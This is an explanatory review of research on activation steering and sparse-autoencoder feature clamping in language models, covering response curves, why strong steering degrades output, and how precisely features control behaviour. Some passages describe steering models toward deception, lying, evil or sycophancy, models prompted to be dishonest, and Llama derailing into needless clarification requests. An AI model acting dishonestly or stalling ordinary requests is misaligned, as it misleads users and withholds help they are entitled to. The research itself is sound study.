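To test the formula, the researchers asked the model questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each followed by a statement that a particular persona would accept or reject. The five personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. The score was the probability of the persona's answer, taken from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". The persona's answer was yes to half the statements and no to the other half, so a vector that only made the model say yes more often would not have raised the score.

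The main model was Llama 3.1 8B. For each persona, the researchers computed a steering vector as a difference between average activations and added it at a single layer. They combined 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10 with 25 example counts from 0 to 128, and averaged each combination over 100 randomly chosen prompts. The S-shaped response to steering appeared between strengths of −3 and 3 for the first three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two.

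They then fitted a, b, γ and k to the averages, leaving out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicting the results for those. The correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the five personas, was 0.98, and for the crossover points it was 0.97. The formula did about as well on Gemma 2 9B, with 0.97 for both, and on Qwen 2.5 7B, with 0.98 and 0.91. The correlation for the probabilities was also 0.98 on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, although that model needed only a few examples to take on a persona. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits the 8B model already tended to endorse, such as an interest in science.

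A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach than it sounds. When the prompt contains more than a few examples, the probabilities stay close to 1 for long stretches, which many rising curves would fit well. Each steering strength left out of the fitting was also close to strengths that were included. The crossover results are stronger evidence, because a curve with the right general shape could still put the boundary in the wrong place.

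The fit is also weak evidence that the model carries out Bayesian inference, because any process in which steering and examples contribute separately to the log-odds would produce the same formula. Ordinary logistic regression, for example, gives this formula without any reference to beliefs or evidence.

The derivation's strongest assumption is that everything after the steered layer acts as a single linear readout. This is nearly true at the end of the network, because the log-odds between two words are the difference between their scores, and the scores are a linear function of the final normalised vector. But in Llama 3.1 8B the steering took place at layer 12 of 32, and many non-linear steps follow that layer. Experiments were therefore needed to show that the log-odds still change steadily.

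A plot of log-odds tests this more directly than a plot of probabilities, which hides any bend after the probability reaches 0.99. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plots log-odds for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the same layers as Bigelow and colleagues. The tests covered questions about psychopathy and open-ended writing. For the writing, Xu and colleagues compared the probability of an answer expressing a concept with that of a matched answer expressing its opposite. The log-odds rose roughly in a straight line at small steering strengths, then bent, and finally levelled off. Xu and colleagues found the same sequence when they scaled up small changes to the model's weights instead of adding a vector. The linear formula therefore holds in the first stretch, and an operator has to measure where that stretch ends.

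### Where the formula fails

Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the concepts non-linearly, that their method of building steering vectors may not suit it, or that it may not represent the concepts at all. Their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

Even in the models that responded, steering usually worked at only one layer or a few. The researchers tried every second layer at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, then ran the main experiments on the most responsive one in each model, so their correlations describe only that layer. The search might also have missed layers that respond only to larger strengths.

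At large strengths the effect reversed. The probability of the persona's answer fell back towards 0.5, which is chance for a yes/no question, even after 128 examples. The reversal began at different strengths for different personas, with the highest for narcissism. The formula cannot represent this reversal because its log-odds keep growing with m.

The formula also describes averages better than individual prompts, as Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge. An average can rise smoothly even when steering has the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the share of such prompts alongside the average effect.

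### Always choosing the top-ranked token

A response can also change abruptly because of how the software picks each token. It can draw the token at random according to the model's probabilities, or always take the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. In the worked example, random sampling would give the target answer about 12 per cent of the time at a strength of 1 and 88 per cent at 3. Greedy decoding would never give it below a strength of 2 and always give it above. On a single prompt, greedy decoding therefore turns a variable whose log-odds change evenly into a perfect switch. It probably accounts in part for the flat stretches in Karl Popper's birth year.

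In a longer response, an early change can affect all the text that follows, because each token depends on the ones before it. A tiny change in the ranking of two tokens at the start can therefore determine whether the model gives a full answer or asks for more information.

Different prompts flip at different steering strengths, so over many prompts the steps can blend into a graded curve. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) appears to report an example. The study compared how six language models respond to requests that conflict mildly with the values they acquired in training, then examined the internals of one, Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Given 100 such requests in their plain form, Llama derailed on 42, nearly always by asking for clarification instead of answering.

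Jalal-Kamali recorded the activations at layer 40 of 80, just before the model began each response. The steering vector was the average activation for the derailed requests minus the average for the answered ones, computed from 50 of the requests and scaled to length 1. Jalal-Kamali then added multiples of this vector at every token while the model responded to the other 50 requests with greedy decoding. A panel of six models, including Llama, labelled the responses.

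| Steering strength | Derailed responses | Log-odds of that share |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0% | undefined |
| −6 | 4% | −3.2 |
| −3 | 16% | −1.7 |
| 0 | 40% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.0 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 12 | 86% | 1.8 |

Each response either derails or doesn't, but the share that derail rises with each increase in steering strength. 23 more requests derail at a strength of 12 than without steering, and the reported significance level implies that no request stopped derailing. This fits the idea that each request has its own threshold. The strongest settings are large interventions, since the typical activation at this layer has a length of 12.1, but the responses remained fluent and on topic.

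The response is uneven around zero. Steering by −6 lowers it by 36 percentage points, while steering by 6 raises it by only 20, and the log-odds rise about three and a half times as fast between −6 and 0 as between 0 and 6. Some of this unevenness could be chance, since there were 50 requests and each counts for 2 points. The result also doesn't directly test the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, which concerns the probability of an answer, not the share of prompts on which that answer comes first.

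The sweep did not include a random vector of the same length as a control. A vector as long as the activation might disturb the model's behaviour whichever way it points, though a disturbance alone would be unlikely to raise the share in one direction and lower it in the other. Jalal-Kamali included a random direction in a separate ablation test. Removing the derailing direction at all 80 layers cut the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data were swapped. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed responses, respectively, even though it changed the wording of most responses.

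Ablation can only bring the activation's position along the direction to zero, while negative steering can push it below zero. Ablation therefore left 10 to 18 per cent of responses derailed, compared with none at a steering strength of −12.

### Regions where small changes do nothing

In both of the explanations so far, the log-odds themselves move steadily, and the abruptness comes from converting them into a probability or a choice of token. Some experiments have found abrupt changes earlier than that, inside the network. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in their last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They recorded the activations A and B of the last token after the first layer, then replaced A with a series of mixtures:

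A + t(B − A), for 50 values of t from 0 to 1

This is the same as steering with the vector B − A at strength t. For each mixture, they measured how far the vector after the last layer had moved from its original position.

For three pairs of dissimilar prompts in Qwen2 0.5B, the output jumped in the middle but hardly changed before or after. For three pairs of similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains stable regions, within which small changes have little effect on the output, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. The plots scale the distance between each pair's final outputs to 1, so the line for similar prompts may represent a much smaller change than the jump for dissimilar ones.

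The softmax function cannot have caused the jumps, because the researchers measured the output before the model converts it to probabilities. They also plotted the difference between the scores of each prompt's top-ranked token, "quiet" and "a" in the example. This difference equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, and it too was flat, then steep, then flat. Plotting the log-odds for a single prompt can therefore distinguish the sources of abruptness. A straight line suggests the S-shaped curve or greedy decoding, while a line that is flat and then steep suggests a stable region.

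Training seems to create these regions. Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. Before training, the typical curve was close to a straight line. It became steeper in the middle as training went on, and was steeper in larger models. The researchers mention similar results for several other model families, but not for Google's Gemma.

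Later experiments on GPT-2 Large traced the flat stretches to the multi-layer perceptrons. In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim mixed activations in much the same way and found that the curve became sharper with each layer. The flat stretches disappeared when they held the output of every multi-layer perceptron constant across the mixtures, but holding the attention blocks constant made little difference. The flat stretches also remained in the version of GPT-2 that Baroni and colleagues had retrained to work without the usual normalisation, so the mechanism differs from that of the entropy neurons.

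Many layers that each respond smoothly can together produce something close to a jump. As a toy example, suppose each layer turns a position x between 0 and 1 into 3x² − 2x³, which moves values below 0.5 a little closer to 0 and values above 0.5 a little closer to 1. One layer turns 0.4 and 0.6 into 0.35 and 0.65. After five layers, the values are 0.03 and 0.97.

The layer at which activations are changed may also help reconcile stable regions with the steady log-odds of the persona experiments. Janiak and colleagues changed the activations after the first layer, so almost the whole network could still sharpen the response. Bigelow and colleagues steered in the middle of the network and averaged over many prompts, which would smooth out any jumps that occurred at different steering strengths. When Janiak and colleagues changed the activations after layer 7 of a somewhat larger Qwen2 model,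 the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle. The steady average in the persona experiments could therefore conceal abrupt changes on individual prompts.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later tested six models, including Gemma 2 9B. They rotated activations at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, without changing their length, and recorded the angle at which the output began to change substantially. Small rotations had little effect on the output in all six models, so at least one version of Gemma has flat stretches too. Directions for recognisable concepts such as gender and wealth, found by contrasting pairs of prompts, usually changed the output more than random directions did at the same angle. A steering vector made this way should therefore leave the flat stretch sooner than random noise of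 the same size.

Concept directions also left it sooner than mixtures of two concept directions. The researchers summarise the difference with an exponent q. If two directions on their own have equal thresholds, an equal mixture of them has to go further by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/q)

The factor is 1 when q = 2, which means the network treats the mixture like either direction alone. It approaches 1.41 when the network responds only to the larger of the two components. The median q for concept directions was 2.3, compared with about 2.0 for random ones. The difference is consistent but small, since at q = 2.3 the mixture has to go only about 5 per cent further than either direction alone.

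Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as a form of error correction. A model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions has to let their directions overlap slightly, so it would benefit from ignoring the small interference this causes while still responding to a concept that is actually present. They acknowledge that the flat stretches could have other causes. Training may make models robust to small disturbances, or later layers may pull a displaced activation back towards the region of natural activations.

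## Why does stronger steering eventually stop working?

The log-odds formula does not explain the reversal at large strengths in the persona experiments. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) offers part of an explanation. The formula treats an answer as a choice between two outcomes, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens whose probabilities must sum to one. A token's probability therefore falls, even as its score rises, if other tokens' scores rise faster.

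### Three competing tokens

Suppose a model has only three tokens, and that at steering strength α their scores are −4 + 2α, −1 + α and 0. Each unit of strength adds 2 to the first score, 1 to the second and nothing to the third. The softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Strength α | First token | Second token | Third token | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
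| 1 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1.71 |

The second token's score rises at every step, but its probability doubles and then falls back to where it started. This happens because the first token's score grows faster. That hardly matters at first, when the first token is very unlikely, but by α = 4 the first token dominates.

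The last column is the average of the three rates (2, 1 and 0), weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. A token's probability rises while its rate is above this average and falls once its rate is below it. Steering shifts probability towards the tokens with high rates, so the average keeps rising. It passes the second token's rate of 1 at exactly α = 2, which is why that token's probability starts to fall there.

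### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any number of tokens in a simplified language model. Its vocabulary divides into concepts that don't overlap, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each context (the text before the token to be predicted) contains tokens from only one concept. A token z follows each context of its own concept with probability a and every other context with a smaller probability b.

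The model stores one freely adjustable vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the token scores. It has no layers. The theory also assumes perfect training, so that the model's probabilities match the data exactly. This is realistic for such a small system. When the researchers trained one, its loss was 1.3318, against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317.

The steering vector is the average of h over some contexts from the target concept, minus the average over the same number of contexts from other concepts. Adding α times this vector changes the probability of token z from p(z) to

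p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and

M(z) = average of log p(z) over the positive contexts − average of log p(z) over the negative contexts

M(z) is the token's rate, the amount each unit of strength adds to its score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call it the token's log-odds, although it compares two groups of contexts rather than a probability with its complement. For a token in the target concept, the rate is log(a/b), which is always positive. If the letter "e" follows lowercase contexts with probability 0.2 and other contexts with probability 0.01, its rate is log 20, or about 3. An off-target token has a negative rate if its concept appears among the negative contexts and a rate of zero if it doesn't.

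The slope of a token's probability is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average of M)

The average of M, weighted by the current probabilities, always rises with α because its slope is the variance of the rates. It therefore passes each intermediate rate exactly once, and the token with that rate reaches its highest probability at that point. The average never passes the highest rate in the vocabulary, so tokens with that rate keep gaining probability, while tokens with the lowest rate keep losing it.

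Off-target tokens peak earlier because their rates are zero or negative, and the average passes those rates before reaching the positive rates of the target tokens. Often an off-target token's peak lies at a negative strength, so positive steering only makes it less likely. But if the prompt strongly favours tokens from the negative contexts, the average starts below zero. Tokens from an unrelated concept can then become more likely as steering strength first increases, before the target tokens overtake them.

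### The concept survives but the variety goes

Although most of its individual tokens peak, the target concept as a whole never does. Let F be the total probability of its tokens:

dF/dα = F(1 − F) × (average rate of target tokens − average rate of all others)

The first average is always positive and the second is never positive, so F always rises. If both averages stayed constant, F would exactly follow the S-shaped curve of the log-odds formula. In practice they change, which stretches the curve. If the first two tokens in the table make up the target concept, their combined probability rises from 0.28 at α = 0 to 0.99 at α = 4.

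At α = 6, however, the first token alone has a probability of 0.95. The model is almost perfectly on topic but outputs the same word nearly every time. As α grows further, all the probability moves to the target tokens with the highest rate.

Other concepts fare differently. One whose tokens all have the lowest rates declines steadily. A concept whose rates lie between the extremes loses all its probability at both very positive and very negative strengths. (The paper's commentary has such concepts returning to their unsteered probability, but the formula in the theorem and its proof both give zero.)

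The theory also covers the cost to the model's predictions in general. The measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next in the data, so higher values are worse. For small strengths, it increases by about

½α² × (the variance of the rates within a context, averaged over contexts)

Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the increase in loss. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum loss, where the curve is flat. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This holds for a perfectly trained model on its training data, but a real model can improve on a narrower task, as with the small gains in mathematics from longer reasoning.

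### The limit in a real transformer

A transformer normalises its vectors, which the simplified model does not. The residual stream carries an added αv to the last layer. The layers in between also react to the change, but each block normalises its input first, so the amount it adds stays bounded however large α becomes. At very large strengths, the final vector is therefore almost entirely αv. The last normalisation removes its size and keeps only its direction:

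scores → W · norm(v) as α → ∞

Here W is the unembedding matrix. The prompt no longer appears in the formula, so the model draws its next token from the same distribution whatever the user asks, and raising the strength further changes nothing. Unlike in the simplified model, the scores settle at finite values, so several tokens can keep some probability.

This limit could explain the reversal in the persona experiments, where only half the statements called for "yes". A model that gives "yes" the same probability for every statement will score 0.5 on average, even if it always answers "yes". The limit could also explain why the log-odds levelled off in Xu and colleagues' experiments. In the simplified model, the target concept's log-odds would have kept growing.

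### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven transformers with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. One was a single-layer model they trained themselves, and the others came from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They steered towards 12 concepts, including evil, joy, lying and mathematics. They computed each steering vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 comparison texts, which the model wrote from an empty prompt in the main experiments.

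The researchers plotted the eight tokens that were most likely at a steering strength of 200. Most rose and then fell in probability as the strength increased, while a few kept rising. Many were clearly related to the concept, such as "horrifying" and "murderous" for evil. But because the tokens were chosen for being likely at a very large strength, the plot gives little information about the rest of the vocabulary. The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate. The dominant tokens generally had extreme rates only when the researchers steered at the last layer. When they steered at early layers, the dominant tokens were often unrelated to the concept.

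Cross-entropy matched the prediction well. On a million tokens of web text, it followed a U-shaped curve around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths in either direction. Steering towards evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The researchers measured a concept's probability by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each steering strength and asking another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. Most curves in the main experiments were roughly S-shaped. Across the wider set of models and layers, the researchers describe the prediction as "more often true than false". Curves were erratic for early layers, Llama 2, and difficult concepts such as lying. In some runs, a punctuation mark became the most likely token over a range of strengths, so the concept disappeared from the text.

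In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of this early rise, though the researchers wrote it after seeing the problem.

The original judging prompt was also lenient because it accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a page that repeats "murderous" counts as a complete success. The prompt is a fair test of the theory's claim about F, but it doesn't reliably show whether the output is useful.

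### Traits that peak and then fade

On a more demanding measure, scores rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting habits such as double spacing. They added each behaviour's steering vector at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for trait expression, coherence and relevance to the question.

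Trait scores rose at small steering strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest strengths. The decline in trait scores does not contradict the theory, in which concept probability keeps rising with strength. A judge can detect the word "murderous" in gibberish, but it can rate how agreeable or manipulative an answer is only if the output still resembles an answer.

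A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. This fits the same explanation, because text can be double-spaced even if it makes no sense. Even among formatting behaviours, though, steering for capital letters often worked less well than asking for them in the prompt.

The shape of the curves is better established than the ranking of the categories, which is inconsistent within the paper. In the sweep over strengths, stock characters and formatting reached the highest trait scores, but in a later comparison, personality traits scored 90.8 and stock characters only 67.1. Steering also greatly reduced the quality of answers. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while answers to prompts that simply asked for the behaviour averaged about 80 and 88.

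Bas and Novak also looked for a way to predict how well a vector would work. The separation between the positive and negative examples used to build it had almost no correlation with the trait score (−0.05). For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed. Averaging over more texts probably removes accidental differences between the two sets, so less of the added vector pushes the model in irrelevant directions.

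Both this study and the tests by Taimeskhanov and colleagues borrow methods from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which automated the creation of steering vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. A language model generates the contrasting prompts, and a judge model scores how strongly the answers show the trait. Anyone who chooses a steering strength with this method has to measure capability separately, because the trait score does not include it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that best expresses the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit.

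Sometimes that range is too narrow to be useful. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B along directions for the five main personality traits used in psychology. The model wrote coherent text at strengths between −0.4 and 0.4, and gibberish outside that range. Within the range, steering changed in unevenly spaced steps which statements about extraversion the model chose from a list, but it had limited influence on open-ended writing. Clamped SAE features also have strength limits.

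### One number changes two things

Steering strengths from different studies are hard to compare because the vectors differ in length, and Frising and Balcells also added theirs at every layer. Even with one vector at one layer, the same strength can affect tokens differently, because adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation.

Suppose the steering vector v has length 1, and the activation has length r and a cosine of c with v. A cosine of 0 means that the two are at right angles. After steering with strength α,

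new length = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

new cosine = (rc + α) / new length

For an activation of length 10 at right angles to v, this gives:

| Strength α | New length | Turn towards v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0° |
| 5 | 11.2 | 27° |
| 10 | 14.1 | 45° |
| 20 | 22.4 | 63° |
| 40 | 41.2 | 76° |

If an activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to the steering direction v, a steering strength of 10 turns it by 45 degrees. Increasing the strength from 20 to 40 turns it by only 13 more degrees but nearly doubles its length. If the activation had length 40, a strength of 10 would turn it by just 14 degrees. As the strength grows, the activation's direction approaches that of v, so the turn never exceeds 90 degrees.

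In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the effects of direction and length in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For truthfulness, toxicity and two sets of texts with positive or negative sentiment, they first trained linear classifiers on the activations, on the same activations rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. Rescaling made almost no difference to accuracy, and the classifiers that used only length stayed near chance, so the concepts were evidently encoded in the direction.

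Rotating an activation towards v while keeping its length fixed can damage a model more than adding v does, although that result seems to favour rotation. Aparin and Gaintseva compared the two methods, choosing a separate strength for each token so that both reached the same cosine, γ. The steered vectors then pointed the same way and differed only in length. At high values of γ, rotation damaged the model much more, causing larger increases in perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) and larger losses on MMLU.

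They then rotated the activations and multiplied their length by a factor β:

h′ = βr(γv + √(1 − γ²)·n)

Here n is the unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to v. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steering tasks varied by at most about 2.5 percentage points across the values of β tested. The best β may be above 1.2, the largest value tested.

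When rotation keeps the vector's length fixed, increasing the part along v shrinks the part at right angles to it. At γ = 0.7, the part at right angles is √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.71, of the total length. Addition leaves that part unchanged and makes the whole vector longer. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that rotation leaves less room for other information the model needs, and that extra length restores that room.

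This is hard to reconcile with how transformers read the residual stream. The next block normalises its input, so it receives the same mixture of concept and context whatever the value of β. Length matters when the block adds its output to the stream, because the same output changes the direction of a longer vector less. More length would therefore help preserve the steered direction through the remaining layers, but it isn't obvious why that should make ordinary text easier to predict.

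In another comparison, however, the researchers used one strength for all tokens and found that rescaling the steered activations to their original length made little difference to the model's behaviour. Length therefore seems to matter mainly when the method forces every token to a high cosine. In all of these experiments, they steered at a single layer, three quarters of the way through each model.

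### Steering only the tokens that need it

If a fixed strength overshoots on some tokens and falls short on others, one remedy is to make the change depend on where each token's activation already lies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. They told the models in system prompts to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion.

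Both methods use a boundary m, the position along the direction that best separates the good answers from the bad ones. Tokens above m stay as they are. One method moves every token below m to the same target position, which amounts to clamping with a condition attached. The other reflects the token across the boundary, so that a token at position ρ moves to

ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

With m = 2 and α = 1, a token at −1 moves to 5, a token at 1.5 moves to 2.5, and a token at 3 stays at 3. If ordinary steering moved the first token to 5, it would move the others to 7.5 and 9.

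On Llama, all three methods restored much of the desired behaviour at their best settings. Honesty scores reached roughly 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence at 87 to 89, and compassion reached 71 to 78. Coherence was high partly because the researchers only accepted settings that kept at least 90 per cent of the well-behaved model's coherence, so the capability tests are more informative. Even at its chosen setting, ordinary steering lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of how well a model follows instructions and holds a conversation. At higher strengths, those scores collapsed. The reflection method preserved capability scores best.

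The difference also grew over a conversation. In ten-turn exchanges with a simulated user in distress, coherence declined under ordinary steering but held up under the other two methods. Ordinary steering also made the model repeat itself most, both in these exchanges and in five-turn ones about honesty.

Moving tokens to a fixed target reduced capability in one case, when Llama was steered for honesty. In that case, the activations for ordinary test questions lay near or below the boundary, so the method altered tokens unrelated to honesty. The reflection method was probably safer because it barely moves a token already close to the boundary.

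## How well does clamping a feature control behaviour?

The best-known use of clamping involves a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. The largest had about 34 million features, roughly 65 per cent of which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The bridge feature's value was highest on references to the bridge, in several languages, and lower on references to similar bridges and other monuments.

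When the researchers clamped this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also increased the feature in *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration that ran for about a day in May 2024, and the model's replies kept mentioning the bridge.

Clamping other features had equally recognisable effects. One of these features responded to errors in computer code. Clamping it at 3 times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code, while clamping it at −5 times its maximum made the model give the result that buggy code would have produced without the bug.

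### What the multiples mean

Templeton and colleagues measured the clamped value in multiples of the highest value the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data. They usually clamped features to values between −10 and 10. At around ±100, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. A feature's natural value is never negative, so a setting of −5 is outside the range that ordinary text produces.

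Settings within the natural range were usually too weak to have an interesting effect. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because ordinary text activates several related features together, while their experiments changed only one. The famous examples therefore used settings well outside the natural range. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the feature only at the top of its natural range. When the feature is active at a typical level, Anthropic's own rating system rates the text as irrelevant to the bridge. Testing one or two settings per feature also reveals little about the response curve.

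The autoencoder reproduces each activation imperfectly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, it accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance, so up to about a third could remain in the error term. Templeton and colleagues changed the feature's value in the reconstruction and then added the original error back. Without that step, the model would have lost the unexplained part of every activation, and its output could have changed even with all the features at their natural values. But any information about the bridge in the error term survives, so clamping the feature at zero does not guarantee that the concept is gone.

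### Features related to social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features from the same autoencoder more systematically. Most concerned gender, age, race, disability, politics or neutrality. The researchers tried nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a biomedical test, and bias with BBQ, a multiple-choice test covering nine kinds of social bias. They also asked the model about abortion and immigration.

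For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest between steering strengths of −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Results for PubMedQA were similar. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) illustrates the decline with completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model produced completions with both "he" and "she". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" at 5, it used "she" and added a comment about the history of nursing. At 12, the completion changed the subject to the number of men in elementary teaching.

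Within the usable range, some features strongly affected the behaviour their labels suggest, but also affected other behaviours. The table gives the change as the strength rises from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10 |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13 |
| Pro-life stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50 |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 |
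| Pro-life stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9 |

These figures appear to be percentage points, since Anthropic describes a fall from 25 per cent to nearly zero as a decrease of 25 per cent. The gender feature changed age bias more than gender bias, and the pro-life feature changed answers about immigration over five times as much as the immigration feature did. Turning up "awareness" of gender bias unexpectedly raised the bias score.

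Two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", gave more useful control. Turning up either one tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias. At a strength of 5, "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the age bias score by 17 points and the overall score by about 3, without a clear loss of accuracy on BBQ.

The table compares only the ends of the range, so it does not show how gradual the changes were in between. The measurements were also noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers.

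Prompts can also have off-target effects. When Durmus and colleagues put a view about abortion in the prompt instead of clamping a feature, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16 to 51 per cent, depending on the view. As with features, a stronger instruction did not always have a stronger effect. Telling the model to generally oppose abortion produced 83 per cent anti-abortion answers, but telling it to strongly oppose abortion produced 68 per cent.

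### Whether a precise setting gives a precise change

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that the evidence for a usable range has a gap, because a feature could leave test scores intact at strengths from −5 to 5 by having little effect on anything. They tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

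The basic result held up. The unsteered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. With a coffee feature from layer 18 at a strength of 2, it answered coffee. At −2, the model left coffee out of a sentence about Swedish breakfasts, though it had mentioned coffee there when unsteered.

The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer, although Ronge and colleagues judged this from examples and did not measure it systematically. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering in late layers had little effect. Useful strengths also varied between features. The coffee feature worked at a strength of 2, but the researchers used 10 for a feature related to sadness and 15 for one related to phrases such as "would have".

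These numbers are not comparable with Anthropic's. Ronge and colleagues say their coefficient multiplies the feature's existing value, with 0 meaning no change. Taken literally, this could not introduce coffee where the feature is inactive. In their appendix, they say the coefficient multiplies the feature's vector, which sounds more like ordinary steering.

They then asked whether features can be steered precisely, and tried several strengths on three more of them.

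| Feature | Start of the sentence | First answer at each strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | My favorite sport is | baseball (0), soccer (1), tennis (2) |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | margarita (0), coffee (5), tea (6 and 8) |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | hummingbird (0), American robin (2, 5 and 10) |

Clamping a feature largely fails to control behaviour well. Small changes in strength can have disproportionate effects, and a feature can produce something related to its label without producing what the label describes. The coffee-and-health feature left almost no room for adjustment. The model's first answer was coffee at strength 5 and tea at strength 6, and its grammar had begun to break down by strength 8.

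The examples are weaker evidence about the response curve, because each one is a single sampled reply. The tennis result could come from a smooth change in probabilities. If steering raises the score for soccer a little and the score for tennis a lot, soccer can overtake baseball first, and tennis can then overtake both. The probability of the second token in the earlier three-token example rises and falls in this way. Tea is harder to explain, because a coffee feature should favour coffee over tea. But that reply began "a simple cup of hot", so the earlier change in wording may have led to "tea". Recording the probabilities of the competing answers at closely spaced strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

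### Features that are hard to tell apart

An operator also has to choose which feature to clamp. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across the 32 layers, five of them in layer 18. Large autoencoders often split one concept into several narrower features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to eleven in the largest.

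If the five coffee features were distinct in this way, each should respond most strongly to its own part of the subject. The researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture, and compared the features' activations. Two of the five features each responded more to their own words than the other four did, so the researchers' conclusion that the labels cannot tell the features apart is slightly too strong. Still, someone who chose a feature by its label would often have chosen badly.

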